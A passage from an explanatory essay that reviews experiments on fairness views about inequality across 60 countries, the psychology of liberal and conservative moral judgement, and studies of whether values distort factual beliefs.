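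A review by the same economists, *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), gives a formula for each view. Suppose Ana makes 6 baskets, which sell for $1 each, and Ben makes 3, which sell for $4 each because of a fashion neither could have predicted. Together they earn $18. The egalitarian formula divides the total equally, so each gets $9. The meritocratic formula divides it in proportion to output, so Ana gets $12 and Ben $6. The libertarian formula divides it in proportion to each worker's sales, so Ana gets $6 and Ben $12. All three formulas use the same figures, and more facts about the baskets would not resolve the disagreement.

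Each spectator sees only one version of the experiment, so the economists can't tell which view any one person holds. Instead, they estimate the share of people holding each view by comparing the two groups. Suppose that in some country 30% of spectators accept inequality in the luck version and 75% accept it in the merit version. The 30% who accept it even when a lottery caused it are the libertarians. The 25% who divide the money equally even when one worker did better are the egalitarians. The remaining 45% are the meritocrats. This works because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and because few people would accept inequality caused by luck but reject it when it was earned.

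### What the spectators chose

The economists score each division by its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With two workers, this is the difference between their payments divided by the total, so it is 1 if one worker gets everything, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, the average was 0.366 in the luck version, 0.678 in the merit version and 0.417 in the version with a cost. People accepted 85% more inequality from performance than from luck, but only 14% more when correcting it had a cost.

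The effect of cost is surprisingly small, given that economists have usually treated losses from redistribution as the main argument for tolerating inequality. In the version with a cost, dividing the money equally destroys $2 of the $6, yet the average spectator redistributed almost as much as when it was free. Almås and colleagues report in their review that only about a third of the countries showed any clear effect of cost. The 2020 draft put the effect of merit at 0.26 instead of 0.31, but even that is five times the effect of cost.

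Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, reports from the published article that 37% of people in the whole sample are meritocrats, 37% libertarians and 27% egalitarians (figures are rounded). The shares vary widely by country. Meritocrats are most common in Canada (70%), Australia (68%) and Italy (65%), and libertarians in China (71%), Vietnam (64%) and Uganda (63%). Most of the variation is in how people treat inequality caused by luck. Norwegians accepted the least inequality from a lottery and usually divided the money equally, while a large majority in China left the lottery's result unchanged.

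Meritocrats are more common in rich countries. The review gives a correlation of 0.62 between their share of the population and the logarithm of national income per person, so income statistically accounts for nearly 40% of the variation between countries. This doesn't show that wealth makes people meritocrats. People who live under institutions that reward performance may come to think such rewards are fair, or voters who already think so may build such institutions, which then help the economy grow. Rich countries also differ in other ways. Almås told the University of Zurich, in AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, that the meritocratic view is found mainly in countries that are richer, more equal, more individualistic and democratic.

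### Norwegians and Americans

The global study grew out of a smaller one. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) gave the same three versions to 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians. They tested whether Americans and Scandinavians share a meritocratic view and differ only in their beliefs about why some people are rich. If that were true, the two groups should have made the same choices once they had the same facts.

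Americans divided the money more unequally than Norwegians did. The average Gini was 0.43 among Americans and 0.24 among Norwegians, a gap close to the real one between the two countries' incomes. The difference arose because more Americans were libertarians and more Norwegians were egalitarians. Meritocrats were about as common in both countries, at 37.5% of Americans and 42.5% of Norwegians. The cost of redistribution had almost no effect on how people in either country divided the money.

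The study also found that conservatives in both countries accepted more inequality than everyone else in all three versions, but this political gap was significantly smaller than the gap between the United States and Norway. Some of the disagreement between left and right over inequality therefore remains even when both sides agree on the facts.

### Beliefs about luck, work and taxes

In the second half of the global study, Gallup asked people about inequality in their own country. Each person rated some of nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that the rich are richer than the poor mainly because they have had more luck, and another was that the rich would work and invest less if the government raised their taxes. The rest covered causes such as hard work, innate ability, family opportunities and crime. The statements left out some beliefs that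 may also matter, such as zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's gain tends to be another's loss. Everyone also said whether the gap between rich and poor was unfair and whether the government should reduce it.

People around the world tend to believe that inequality comes more from luck than from merit. They disagree more about what redistribution costs. Yet Almås and colleagues found that beliefs about the cost explain little about people's attitudes to policy or how much their governments redistribute, whereas fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality are both important. This casts some doubt on Assadi's suggestion that people who argue over tax rates mostly expect different effects on employment and wages. They may well expect different effects, but settling that question would probably change fewer minds than settling where rich people's money came from. These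 findings are all correlations, so they don't show that attitudes cause policy.

According to the 2020 draft, people who chose more equal divisions in the experiment wanted more government redistribution, as did people who thought that inequality came from luck, family background, selfishness or crime. People who thought it came from hard work wanted less. The draft also reports that fairness views and beliefs were uncorrelated, so knowing how someone divided the workers' money doesn't help predict what they think causes inequality. If that is right, values and beliefs vary separately here, as the made-up tax example assumed, and it makes sense to ask how much each contributes to views on redistribution.

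Values and factual beliefs do still interact. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, used similar experiments and large surveys in the United States and five European countries. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed widely in their support for taxes and benefits. A belief that success reflects merit strongly predicted the views of meritocrats, but predicted everyone else's less strongly. As the definitions suggest, a meritocrat needs to know whether a fortune came from work or luck before judging it, while a strict egalitarian or libertarian does not.

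Mistakes about facts can also look like differences in values. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden studied how people judge inequality when they have limited information about its cause. Suppose that a lottery decides the pay in 80 of 100 pairs of workers and performance decides it in the other 20. A spectator gets a report that is right 70% of the time, and it attributes one pair's inequality to performance. Across all 100 pairs, such reports would name performance correctly in 14 of the 20 performance pairs and wrongly in 24 of the 80 lottery pairs. Only 14 of those 38 reports, or 37%, are correct, so the inequality is probably due to luck. A meritocrat who works this out will share the money. A meritocrat who forgets how common the lotteries are will trust the report, leave the winner with everything and look like a libertarian. Cappelen and colleagues also found that meritocrats who ignore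 such reports often act like egalitarians, and they conclude that poor reasoning may explain as much of people's acceptance of inequality as fairness views do. The global experiment avoids this problem by telling spectators the cause of the inequality, but people arguing about inequality in everyday life aren't told the cause.

### Small sums, strangers and the meaning of luck

The evidence suggests that the small stake of six dollars matters little. Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that high stakes don't significantly change measured fairness preferences. They also found that most of their respondents held intermediate positions and few were strictly egalitarian or libertarian. This is a bigger problem for the global study. Its three shares add up to 100% by construction, so it counts people with mixed views as if they held one of the three.

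The spectators were also deciding about strangers and had nothing to lose. In another experiment, Norwegian 15-year-olds divided money that they and a partner had earned equally. All three views called for an equal split, but on average the teenagers kept more than half. Self-interest and loyalty will both add to conflict in real politics. The 2022 review cites research in Georgia and Sierra Leone in which people with more exposure to war became more egalitarian towards their own group but not towards outsiders. The 60-country experiment therefore measures only part of what people disagree about. That part has some connection with life outside the experiment, since people from more unequal societies also chose more unequal divisions.

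A spectator who would rather not interfere also leaves the money alone, and the method counts that person as a libertarian. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) raises this possibility for China. NHH's *Inequality acceptance in China* describes a survey in which Chinese respondents considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. They also supported government redistribution about as strongly as Germans and much more strongly than Americans. These answers are hard to reconcile with 71% of people in China being content with whatever a lottery gives them, so that figure is probably too high.

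Some respondents may not have accepted the facts the economists gave them. Tungodden says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in some cultures have no notion of luck and believe that everything that happens has a meaning. Someone who believes fate or God picked the winner of a lottery would not see the result as arbitrary, and would see redistributing the money as overruling a decision. This person disagrees with a Norwegian meritocrat about how the world works, but the experiment would record the disagreement as a difference in values. The economists plan to study the role of religion.

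A lottery is also an unusually obvious form of luck. In real life, luck often works through opportunities, as when one child goes to a better school and later does better at work. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) reports that more Americans decline to redistribute anything when luck takes this form. This is partly a problem of facts, since people find it hard to work out how much the unequal start affected the result. The global study therefore probably overstates how often meritocrats would correct for luck outside the laboratory.

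### Whether the split over luck is a learned rule

People learn some of their ideas of fairness. Most Norwegian fifth-graders are egalitarians, but from the seventh grade most are meritocrats. The 2022 review describes an American trial that randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time pre-school. More than two years later, those children were more egalitarian than the control group. Adults change too. People who have been unemployed become less willing to accept that others are entitled to what they earned.

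A learned value can still be a value, so it matters more whether people would drop it if they discovered some fact. In one follow-up, adults in Shanghai and Norway decided how to reward pairs of children. NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* reports that those who felt more strongly that children should learn that life isn't always fair were also more willing to leave the rewards unequal. This conviction was stronger in Shanghai. Part of the tolerance for luck there may therefore depend on a prediction that unequal treatment prepares children for adult life, and good evidence against that prediction might change some minds.

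Other parts of people's fairness views seem to depend less on facts. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) finds that Americans accept inequality due to talent more readily than inequality due to luck, although a meritocrat might be expected to treat the two alike because nobody chooses their inborn talents. The preference remains after accounting for beliefs about how much people control each, so correcting those beliefs would not remove it.

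The experiment also leaves scarcity in place. The spectators had a fixed $6 to divide, so one worker could gain only if the other lost. Some spectators who disagreed about the division might not have cared about it if both workers had already been rich. The disagreement that remains once the facts are settled is therefore an upper limit on the value conflict that would remain here if scarcity were removed too.

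### How many clashes would survive

The shares of the three views allow a rough estimate of how much less people would clash if they agreed on the facts. In this estimate, two people picked at random from the global sample see the same difference in pay, and they clash if one would let it stand and the other would equalise it. The estimate assumes that 37% of people are libertarians, 27% egalitarians and 36% meritocrats, with the shares adjusted to total 100%, and that people's beliefs about the facts are unrelated to which view they hold.

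If both people know that luck caused the difference, only libertarians will let it stand, so the chance of a clash is 2 × 0.37 × 0.63, or 47%. If both know that performance caused it, only egalitarians will object, and the chance is 2 × 0.27 × 0.73, or 39%. If one believes it was luck and the other believes it was performance, the chance rises to 0.37 × 0.27 + 0.63 × 0.73, or 56%. Agreement on the facts would therefore leave at least two-thirds of these clashes in place. The true share may be lower, since the sample probably includes some people who look like libertarians only because they prefer not to interfere.

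The result is very different in a country like Canada, where 70% of people are meritocrats. If the other 30% are evenly divided between egalitarians and libertarians, two Canadians with opposite beliefs about where the money came from would disagree about who should have it about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for two who agreed on where it came from. Finding out where the money came from would end most of these disagreements, because most Canadians share a principle that makes the answer depend on the facts.

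## The American left and right: different values or different beliefs about harm

Some psychologists think that in most of their disagreements, American liberals and conservatives share a principle and differ over the facts, much as Canadians do over pay. On this view, both sides think it wrong to hurt the vulnerable, and they argue about immigration, policing and abortion because they disagree about who is vulnerable. Other psychologists think the two sides start from different moral concerns. If so, they would go on arguing even if they agreed about who gets hurt.

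### Several moral concerns or one

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues, holds that moral judgement rests on several basic concerns. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, a study of persuasion, lists five: care (concern about suffering), fairness (concern about justice, equality and discrimination), loyalty (putting one's own group first), authority (respect for rank and tradition) and sanctity (purity and the avoidance of anything disgusting). Liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives endorse loyalty, authority and sanctity more strongly.

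The theory therefore predicts that each side will blame the other for different offences. In the examples in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, liberals accuse conservatives of lacking compassion for the vulnerable, and conservatives accuse liberals of lacking love and respect for the nation. If the theory is right, much of American politics is value conflict that would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. For example, someone who values loyalty for its own sake will object to burning the flag even if they agree that it hurts nobody.

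The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues argue that moral judgment rests on perceived harm rather than on several basic concerns. In their theory of dyadic morality, people judge an act immoral when they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim, even when the act is blasphemy or flag burning. People who share this template can still reach opposite verdicts because they may disagree about whether a corporation can have intentions, whether witchcraft can injure anyone, or whether a fetus can be a victim.

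In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) tested the part of the theory about victims. They ran twelve studies, with more than 6,000 participants according to a University at Buffalo news article, *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views* (Manne, 2026). They call beliefs about who is especially open to harm "assumptions of vulnerability". An earlier manuscript, with eight studies, gives the most detailed figures, and the published figures may differ slightly.

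### Four kinds of possible victim

The measure consists of three statements about a person, group or thing: that it is especially vulnerable to being harmed, to mistreatment, and to victimisation. Participants rate each from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (completely vulnerable), and the researchers average the three. In a pilot study, an orphan girl scored 4.13 and the chief executive of a large company 1.85.

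Womick and colleagues asked 381 Americans to rate 20 targets, including babies, frogs, robots, dictators and God. The more vulnerable people thought a target was, the more immoral they thought it was to hurt it, and this link was about equally strong on the left and the right. But liberals rated animals, criminals and civil rights leaders as more vulnerable than conservatives did, while conservatives gave higher vulnerability ratings to fetuses, God and corporations.

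The researchers next chose twelve targets that often come up in American political arguments. Ratings by 932 people fell into four clusters. In the study, "Othered" means groups outside the centre of power.

| Cluster | Targets | Average rating | Correlation with conservatism | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | −0.36 | 10% |
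| Othered | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | −0.47 | 5% |
| Powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | 0.26 | 4% |

For the last column, participants judged acts against members of each cluster, such as dumping plastic in a forest, reporting a family of illegal immigrants to the police, showing no respect to a police officer, or burning a Bible for fun. The column shows how much of the variation in these judgements vulnerability ratings explained beyond what participants' ideology and answers to a moral foundations questionnaire already explained.

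The two sides agree about the ranking. Jake Womick, one of the lead researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, that even people at the extremes of left and right think immigrants and transgender people are more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. They disagree about the size of the difference. People on the far left see a huge gap, while people on the far right see a small one. (Manne's article says that conservatives view all these groups as equally vulnerable, which overstates the finding.)

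### How much of the disagreement vulnerability explains

According to the published paper's abstract, assumptions of vulnerability usually explain the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations do. Dolan describes the study that compared the two directly by asking 484 people about eight contested issues, including transgender rights and health insurance regulation. Vulnerability ratings were much stronger predictors than moral foundations on issues involving the environment and marginalised groups. Dolan doesn't report the same advantage on issues involving the powerful or the divine.

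A theory can do better than its rival without explaining most of the disagreement, though. An experiment with 400 people gives some idea of how much remains unexplained. Participants read three scenarios that mostly offend liberals, such as a florist refusing to work with a gay couple, and three that mostly offend conservatives, such as students burning the American flag. On a standardised scale, where 0 means no relationship, the link between conservatism and condemnation was −0.47 for the scenarios that offend liberals and 0.39 for those that offend conservatives. Among people who gave the same vulnerability ratings, the links shrank to −0.29 and 0.26.

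About three-fifths of the first link and two-thirds of the second therefore remained. These figures roughly estimate how much of each link would persist if liberals and conservatives agreed about who is vulnerable. Three survey questions can't capture everything people believe about a group, so a better measure might have explained more. But the ratings may also contain moral judgements, in which case factual beliefs explain less than these results suggest.

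### Whether vulnerability is a factual belief

Womick and colleagues treat assumptions of vulnerability as beliefs about the world that influence moral judgements but are not themselves moral. This distinction matters to them because they accuse moral foundations theory of circularity. Its questionnaire asks people to judge matters of sex and religion, and its proponents then use the answers to explain how people judge sex and religion.

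Their own questions have a similar problem. A storm can harm a person, but "mistreatment" and "victimisation" normally mean wrongful harm. Suppose two people expect the same number of deportations and the same hardship for the families involved, but one thinks deportation is unjust and the other thinks it is a fair penalty for breaking the law. The first can reasonably rate immigrants as more vulnerable to mistreatment than the second does, even though they agree about what will happen. The survey would then record a difference in values as a difference in beliefs.

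Abortion shows that even the word "harm" may not be neutral. Nobody disputes that an abortion ends the life of a four-week-old fetus. Whether the fetus feels anything is a factual question, and good evidence might change the minds of people who oppose abortion because they think it does. But others believe that killing a fetus wrongs it whether or not it feels anything. They will rate the fetus as highly vulnerable, and evidence that it feels nothing would give them no reason to lower that rating.

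When people rate how vulnerable the powerful are, they also mix facts with values. How often people attack police officers is a matter of record. But in a study of 920 people, those who saw the powerful as more vulnerable were more likely to regard deference to authority as a moral duty, even among equally conservative people. They may think that officers deserve deference because officers face danger. Or they may already respect the police and therefore notice the dangers more. This is plausible because *Motivated political reasoning* (Barron, Becker and Huck, 2025) found that thinking about values affects people's factual beliefs. A conservative and a liberal could also accept the same injury statistics and still disagree about whether it is wrong to be rude to an officer who is in no danger.

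The Divine is the hardest cluster to describe as a set of beliefs about harm. To test whether people think sacred objects can suffer, the researchers asked 396 participants how vulnerable various things were and to what extent they were alive or had a mind. The American flag and the Bible together scored 2.38 for vulnerability, compared with 4.60 for a baby and a young child and 1.36 for a frying pan and a block of concrete. But they scored only 1.40 for being alive, where 1 means not at all. Conservatives gave higher ratings on both measures, and Womick and colleagues conclude that people see these objects as vulnerable in more than a metaphorical sense.

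Calling the flag or the Bible vulnerable is probably close to a metaphor for most participants. In the researchers' analysis, beliefs about whether these objects are alive account for about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing them as vulnerable (0.07 out of 0.26). The rest must have another source, and the obvious candidate is reverence. Someone who reveres the flag may call it vulnerable because people can insult it.

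God is different, because whether God exists is a factual question. When the researchers repeated the survey with 1,832 religious Americans, the correlation between conservatism and seeing the Divine as vulnerable to harm fell from 0.26 to 0.08. The two samples differ in other ways too, but this suggests that the political gap over the Divine is largely a gap between believers and non-believers. If so, it is a factual disagreement, though available evidence is unlikely to settle it. This does not explain every objection to blasphemy, since some believers think that people cannot injure God but still owe God respect.

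Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, another of the researchers, told Manne that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". The studies support a weaker claim, that both sides care about victims but disagree about who the victims are. Part of that disagreement is about who or what deserves moral concern, and agreement on the facts would not resolve that part.

### Changing how vulnerable someone seems

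The correlations don't show whether seeing someone as vulnerable causes people to condemn an act or the other way round. To find out, the researchers gave 506 Americans a story about the head of an investment bank, who is walking to her car at dusk after working late. A homeless man asks her for money. She has plenty but hurries past. Some participants first wrote a few sentences about how the executive might be vulnerable, others wrote about how the homeless man might be, and a control group wrote nothing.

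Writing about the executive's vulnerability made her refusal seem less wrong, with an average rating of 3.85 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.34 in the control group. Writing about the homeless man made almost no difference (4.38). Dolan reports that it made the refusal seem significantly worse, but the manuscript's figures don't support this. Participants already thought homeless people were very vulnerable, so the exercise had little room to change their view.

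This is good evidence that vulnerability can affect moral judgement. But the exercise may have worked by giving participants a new reason for the refusal. After thinking about the dangers facing a woman alone near a parking garage in the evening, they may have decided that she hurried past because she was afraid. They would then be applying the same values to different beliefs about what happened. The manuscript also doesn't report whether the exercise brought liberals and conservatives closer together, which matters most for political disagreement.

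The researchers also checked whether people were just giving the answers their politics seemed to require. In a fast computer task, 278 participants saw a word such as "rainforest" flash up, followed by a Chinese character, and guessed whether the character meant something vulnerable. The word tends to influence the guess even when people try to ignore it. The guesses correlated moderately with people's stated ratings (0.31 to 0.45) but much more weakly with conservatism (no more than 0.18 in either direction). In a separate study, 186 people chose between pairs of real charities. Those who saw a group as more vulnerable tended to choose the charity that helped it, although several of these results were not statistically significant. So the ratings reflect something people really hold, which could be a belief about danger or an attitude of care.

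### The case for separate moral concerns

Moral foundations researchers have long objected to attempts to explain conservative morality as something other than morality. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, a paper critical of the theory, describes one such objection. Other psychologists had argued that people become conservative partly because it reduces fear and uncertainty. Haidt and Graham replied that this argument devalues principles that liberals fail to recognise as moral, such as unconditional loyalty to one's group and respect for one's superiors. They said that liberal morality is narrower because it covers only harm and fairness.

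A similar objection applies to dyadic morality. Many conservatives say that people should respect authority because a society needs order, or simply because respect is due. Interpreting this as a belief that police officers are easily hurt replaces their reason with another one. Graham made a similar complaint in 2015 in *Explaining away differences in moral judgment*, his reply to a suggestion by Gray and a colleague that the scenarios used to study purity were merely strange.

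Another difficulty is that people on both sides sometimes condemn acts that seem to have no victim. A 2015 paper by Frimer, Tell and Haidt, which Womick and colleagues cite, describes liberals who condemned what its title calls the "harmless desecration" of Cerro Torre, a mountain in Patagonia. Gray's side can answer that these liberals saw the mountain as a victim. But if every condemned act counts as evidence that somebody perceived a victim, it is hard to see what could refute the theory. A 2014 paper by Gray, Schein and Ward, also in the manuscript's references, adds to the difficulty by arguing that people automatically move from seeing a sin to seeing suffering. If so, some perceptions of harm result from moral judgements rather than cause them.

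The best test would hold the possible victim fixed and see whether liberals and conservatives still differ. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* did roughly this by naming the group that each moral question was about. When the group was politically moderate, conservatives still put more weight than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, which supports the view that the two sides have different concerns. But when the questions were about conservatives, conservatives cared more than liberals about preventing harm. The paper concludes that genuine moral differences and loyalty to one's own side both play a part.

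The evidence as a whole suggests that both sides care about harm, and that where they direct this concern depends heavily on who the victim is, as Gray's theory predicts. Respect for authority and tradition looks more like a separate value.

Some of the harms people argue about also come from scarcity. Womick and colleagues note that conservatives who oppose illegal immigration often emphasise harm to American business owners and workers. That objection would lose most of its force if nobody's living depended on a job an immigrant might take, but an objection based on the rule of law or on keeping a national culture would not.

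### Shared ends and disputed means

Political scientists have also argued about ends and means. In the journal *Critical Review*, Michael Murakami argues that on the issues most voters consider most important, they largely agree about which outcomes are desirable but disagree about which policies would achieve them. In the same exchange, Morgan Marietta argues against him that ends matter more than means.

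Murakami also explains why politics might look like a clash of values even if he is right. People often think the facts are obvious. Suppose a voter is certain that rent control helps poor tenants and doesn't realise that opponents think it makes housing scarcer. The only explanation the voter can see for their opposition is that they don't care about the poor.

Murakami offers answers to conditional survey questions as evidence that disputes about facts drive public opinion. These questions ask people whether they would still support a policy if it had a particular bad effect. A pollster might ask a supporter of rent control, "Would you still support it if it left fewer homes for poor families?" If supporters say no, their support depends on a belief about consequences, and someone who holds the opposite belief may have the same values.

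The method can easily overstate how much people agree, however. If both groups accept that the made-up tax from earlier would reduce poverty by 10 points, Group A, whose weight on poverty is 0.6, supports it until the loss of growth exceeds 15 points (0.6 × 10 ÷ 0.4). Group B, with a weight of 0.4, stops supporting it at about 6.7 points. If a pollster asks about a loss of 20 points, both groups oppose the tax and appear to share values. At a loss of 10 points, A still supports the tax and B opposes it. A survey has to ask about several sizes of effect to find the point at which people change sides, which shows how they weigh one goal against another.

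A refusal to switch can mislead in the other direction, by making a disagreement about facts look like one about values. Some people who say they would support rent control even if it reduced the supply of homes don't believe it could, so they answer as if it wouldn't. Others mean what they say, because they refuse to trade the value at stake for anything else.

The choice of issues matters too, because Murakami's claim is about the issues that most voters care about most. If these are things like jobs and prices, it is not surprising that people want the same results. Abortion may matter less to the average voter but divide people much more over ends. Voters who endorse all the same ends can also rank them differently, as groups A and B do. This is the best reason to think Marietta is at least partly right, since most policies involve giving up some of one good thing to get more of another.

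### Opponents who seem worse than they are

Americans overestimate how much liberals and conservatives differ in their values. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* asked people to complete the moral foundations questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. They guessed correctly that liberals are more concerned about harm and fairness and conservatives about loyalty, authority and purity, but they exaggerated the differences. This supports neither the view that the two sides have the same values nor the view that their values are completely different.

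A poll by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and the nonprofit Starts With Us found a larger misperception. According to Capitol City Now's *Democrats and Republicans share core values but still distrust each other*, about nine in ten people in each party said that values such as compassion, fairness and personal responsibility were important, but only about a third of either party saw those values in the other side. The poll is better evidence of mistrust than of shared values, because it is easy to call compassion important. A Democrat and a Republican who both do so may still disagree about whether it requires higher welfare payments.

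In *Political Polarization*, Noray, Noray and Zhu (2025), three researchers at Harvard, are testing whether correcting such mistakes would make people friendlier to the other side. For the first trial, they planned to survey 1,000 people, half Republicans and half Democrats. Participants say whether they agree with statements of value related to various policies and predict how the other party answered. A randomly chosen half then learn how the other party actually answered. The researchers measure warmth towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 and through two decisions about real money. Participants choose whether a $50 donation goes to a left-leaning, right-leaning or bipartisan organisation, and how much of a possible $500 prize they would give to Braver Angels, a group that tries to reduce political hostility.

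The trial also includes a more careful version of the conditional question. Participants say which good or bad effects they expect from a policy, and whether they would change their position if they knew for certain that they were wrong about those effects. They then predict how someone on the other side would answer, with a bonus for accuracy. This could reveal whether people underestimate how much their opponents' positions depend on facts, as Murakami's argument implies. In a follow-up trial of 2,000 people, *Political Polarization* (Noray, Noray and Zhu, 2026), participants learn what their opponents think about the value that they themselves prize most. The registry entries for both trials list an end date of 31 December 2026 and no results. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *New research suggests highlighting shared values can bridge America's political divide*, reports on a different study,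 in which emphasising values that Republicans and Democrats share made the country seem less polarised and gave people more hope. But people can feel more hopeful about their opponents without agreeing with them about any policy.

Stanford CDDRL's *Polarization in the United States Reconsidered* describes research by the economist Klaus Desmet, who found that the average values of Democrats and Republicans were almost indistinguishable in 1981 but clearly different by 2017. The values of Americans as a whole had not become more polarised. Americans already held opposed values in 1981, but those differences did not yet line up with party. Desmet suggests that politicians may have discovered which values were best at mobilising voters. If so, political conflict grew even though the underlying disagreement over values did not.

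Disagreement over values is most polarising when people see those values as highly moral, according to Jung and Clifford's *Varieties of Values* (2025). The study examined which of 21 values, including the moral foundations, Americans regard as moral. It combined a national survey with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge profiles whose features vary at random so that researchers can isolate the effect of each feature. The extent to which people saw a value as a moral matter varied widely across the 21. A person can treat someone else's lack of ambition as a matter of taste, but will find it harder to see apparent indifference to cruelty that way. The number of values on which two groups agree is therefore a poor guide to how well they will get along, since they could agree on nearly all 21 and still be hostile because of one that both regard as a test of decency.

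## Experiments on whether values distort factual beliefs

Murakami's view that most Americans want the same results and disagree about how to get them is encouraging only if people's factual beliefs can change independently of their values. A voter who opposes a policy because of a mistaken forecast may change their mind after seeing a better one, but a voter who accepts the forecast because they already oppose the policy can look for another reason to oppose it.

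Group B, which gives poverty a weight of 0.4, scored the made-up tax at 1.6 − 4.8 = −3.2. If good evidence convinces B's members that the tax would reduce poverty by 10 points instead of 4, their score rises to 4 − 4.8 = −0.8. They still narrowly oppose the tax, and better evidence about growth might win them over. But if they want grounds for opposing it, they may raise their estimate of the lost growth from 8 to 12. That returns their score to 4 − 7.2 = −3.2, even though they have fully accepted the evidence about poverty. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence in a way that protects a conclusion one already wants.

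### Thinking about values before judging facts

Barron and colleagues tested whether values influence factual beliefs. In January 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,863 Americans about migration, eating animals, gender equality, abortion, prostitution and same-sex marriage. Participants rated one moral and one factual statement on each topic, using five-point scales. On migration, the moral statement was that people should be free to move between countries, and the factual one was that all countries benefit economically when workers can move freely between them.

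The economists randomly assigned 385 people to answer the moral questions before the factual ones, and 375 to answer only the factual ones. The first group therefore had its values in mind when it judged the facts. The economists did not try to change anyone's values, and they gave neither group new information.

On average, people who had seen the moral questions held almost the same factual beliefs as people who had not, because left and right had moved in opposite directions. Thinking about values had widened the factual gap between left and right by roughly three-quarters, from 0.27 points among people who had not seen the questions to 0.47 among those who had. People on the right had moved about 0.12 points towards the beliefs typical of their side, and people on the left about 0.08 points towards theirs.

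The experiment may well understate the influence of values, because people in the comparison group have values too and may already have fitted their beliefs to them. But the evidence has weaknesses. The economists chose factual statements on which scientists have no clear consensus, since people seem to distort their beliefs more when they don't expect anyone to prove them wrong. Two of their three planned tests of the idea found nothing, and they had not specified the exact analysis for the third in advance. Someone who has just said that abortion should be legal may also want their next answer to sound consistent. When participants could later donate to related charities, thinking about values had no substantial effect on what they gave, so their behaviour doesn't confirm that their beliefs had changed.

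The donations also allowed the economists to test whether self-interest distorts beliefs. For each of six topics, participants could divide $3 between themselves and a charity, and the economists carried out one of the six decisions. Most participants learned of this only after answering the questions, but a group of 377 saw the donation choice on the same screen as the questions. Anyone in that group who wanted to keep the money had a motive to decide that, say, animals feel little pain. Yet the group's beliefs, values and donations were much the same as everyone else's. Another group knew that a stranger would see their answers before deciding how much to donate, and they didn't exaggerate their beliefs either.

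Barron and colleagues suggest that deep values give people a stronger motive to distort their beliefs than money does, but a stake of three dollars is too small to establish this. Many people gave less than a dollar anyway, and some may have persuaded themselves to give more and others to give less. If the result held for large sums, abundance alone would do little to make people's beliefs more accurate, because it would remove only the weaker motive.

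### Unrelated beliefs that go together

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural "fact polarization" trumps cultural "value" polarization*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan points to a different sign that something besides evidence shapes beliefs. Americans disagree more about whether human emissions are heating the planet than about whether progressive taxation is just. Parents in different cultural groups love their daughters equally, but disagree about whether vaccinating girls against a virus linked to cervical cancer protects them or encourages unprotected sex.

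The evidence about that vaccine has no bearing on whether the death penalty deters murder or whether nuclear waste is safe deep underground. If people judged each question on its own evidence, their answer to one shouldn't help predict their answers to the others. But people who share cultural commitments tend to give the same set of answers, which differs from the set other people give.

These packages could form without values distorting each belief separately. Hardly anyone examines the evidence on nuclear waste for themselves. People rely on experts, friends and news outlets, and two people who trust the same ones will end up with the same beliefs on unrelated subjects, even if neither wanted a particular answer. Groups would then differ mainly over whom to trust, which is at least partly a question of fact.

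### Whether people mean what they say

Some survey answers may not express beliefs. The philosopher Michael Hannon, in *Disagreement or Badmouthing*, argues that many apparent political disagreements aren't genuine. He cites a survey in which almost 700 Americans compared photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and Donald Trump's in 2017. Trump supporters were seven times as likely as Clinton voters to say that the half-empty picture of Trump's crowd showed more people. Hannon thinks that some of them could see the correct answer and were using the question to show support for Trump.

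His main evidence comes from experiments that pay people for correct answers. In a study by John Bullock and colleagues (2015), small payments reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by at least 60%. When people could also earn a smaller amount by admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by 80 to 100%. That suggests many respondents had no firm belief and had guessed in their party's favour.

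Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, found that insincere answers add only modestly to the partisan divide in factual beliefs. They asked 2,700 people to judge statements such as "Millions of illegal votes were cast in the 2016 presidential election", after each person had chosen one of five news articles on the subject to read (Dolan 2020, *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*). Paying people for correct answers narrowed the gap between the parties only slightly and did not change which articles they chose, so those who picked partisan sources probably trusted them. Similarly, *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, which used a survey from July 2020, found that disagreements over COVID-19 persisted when wrong answers cost people money.

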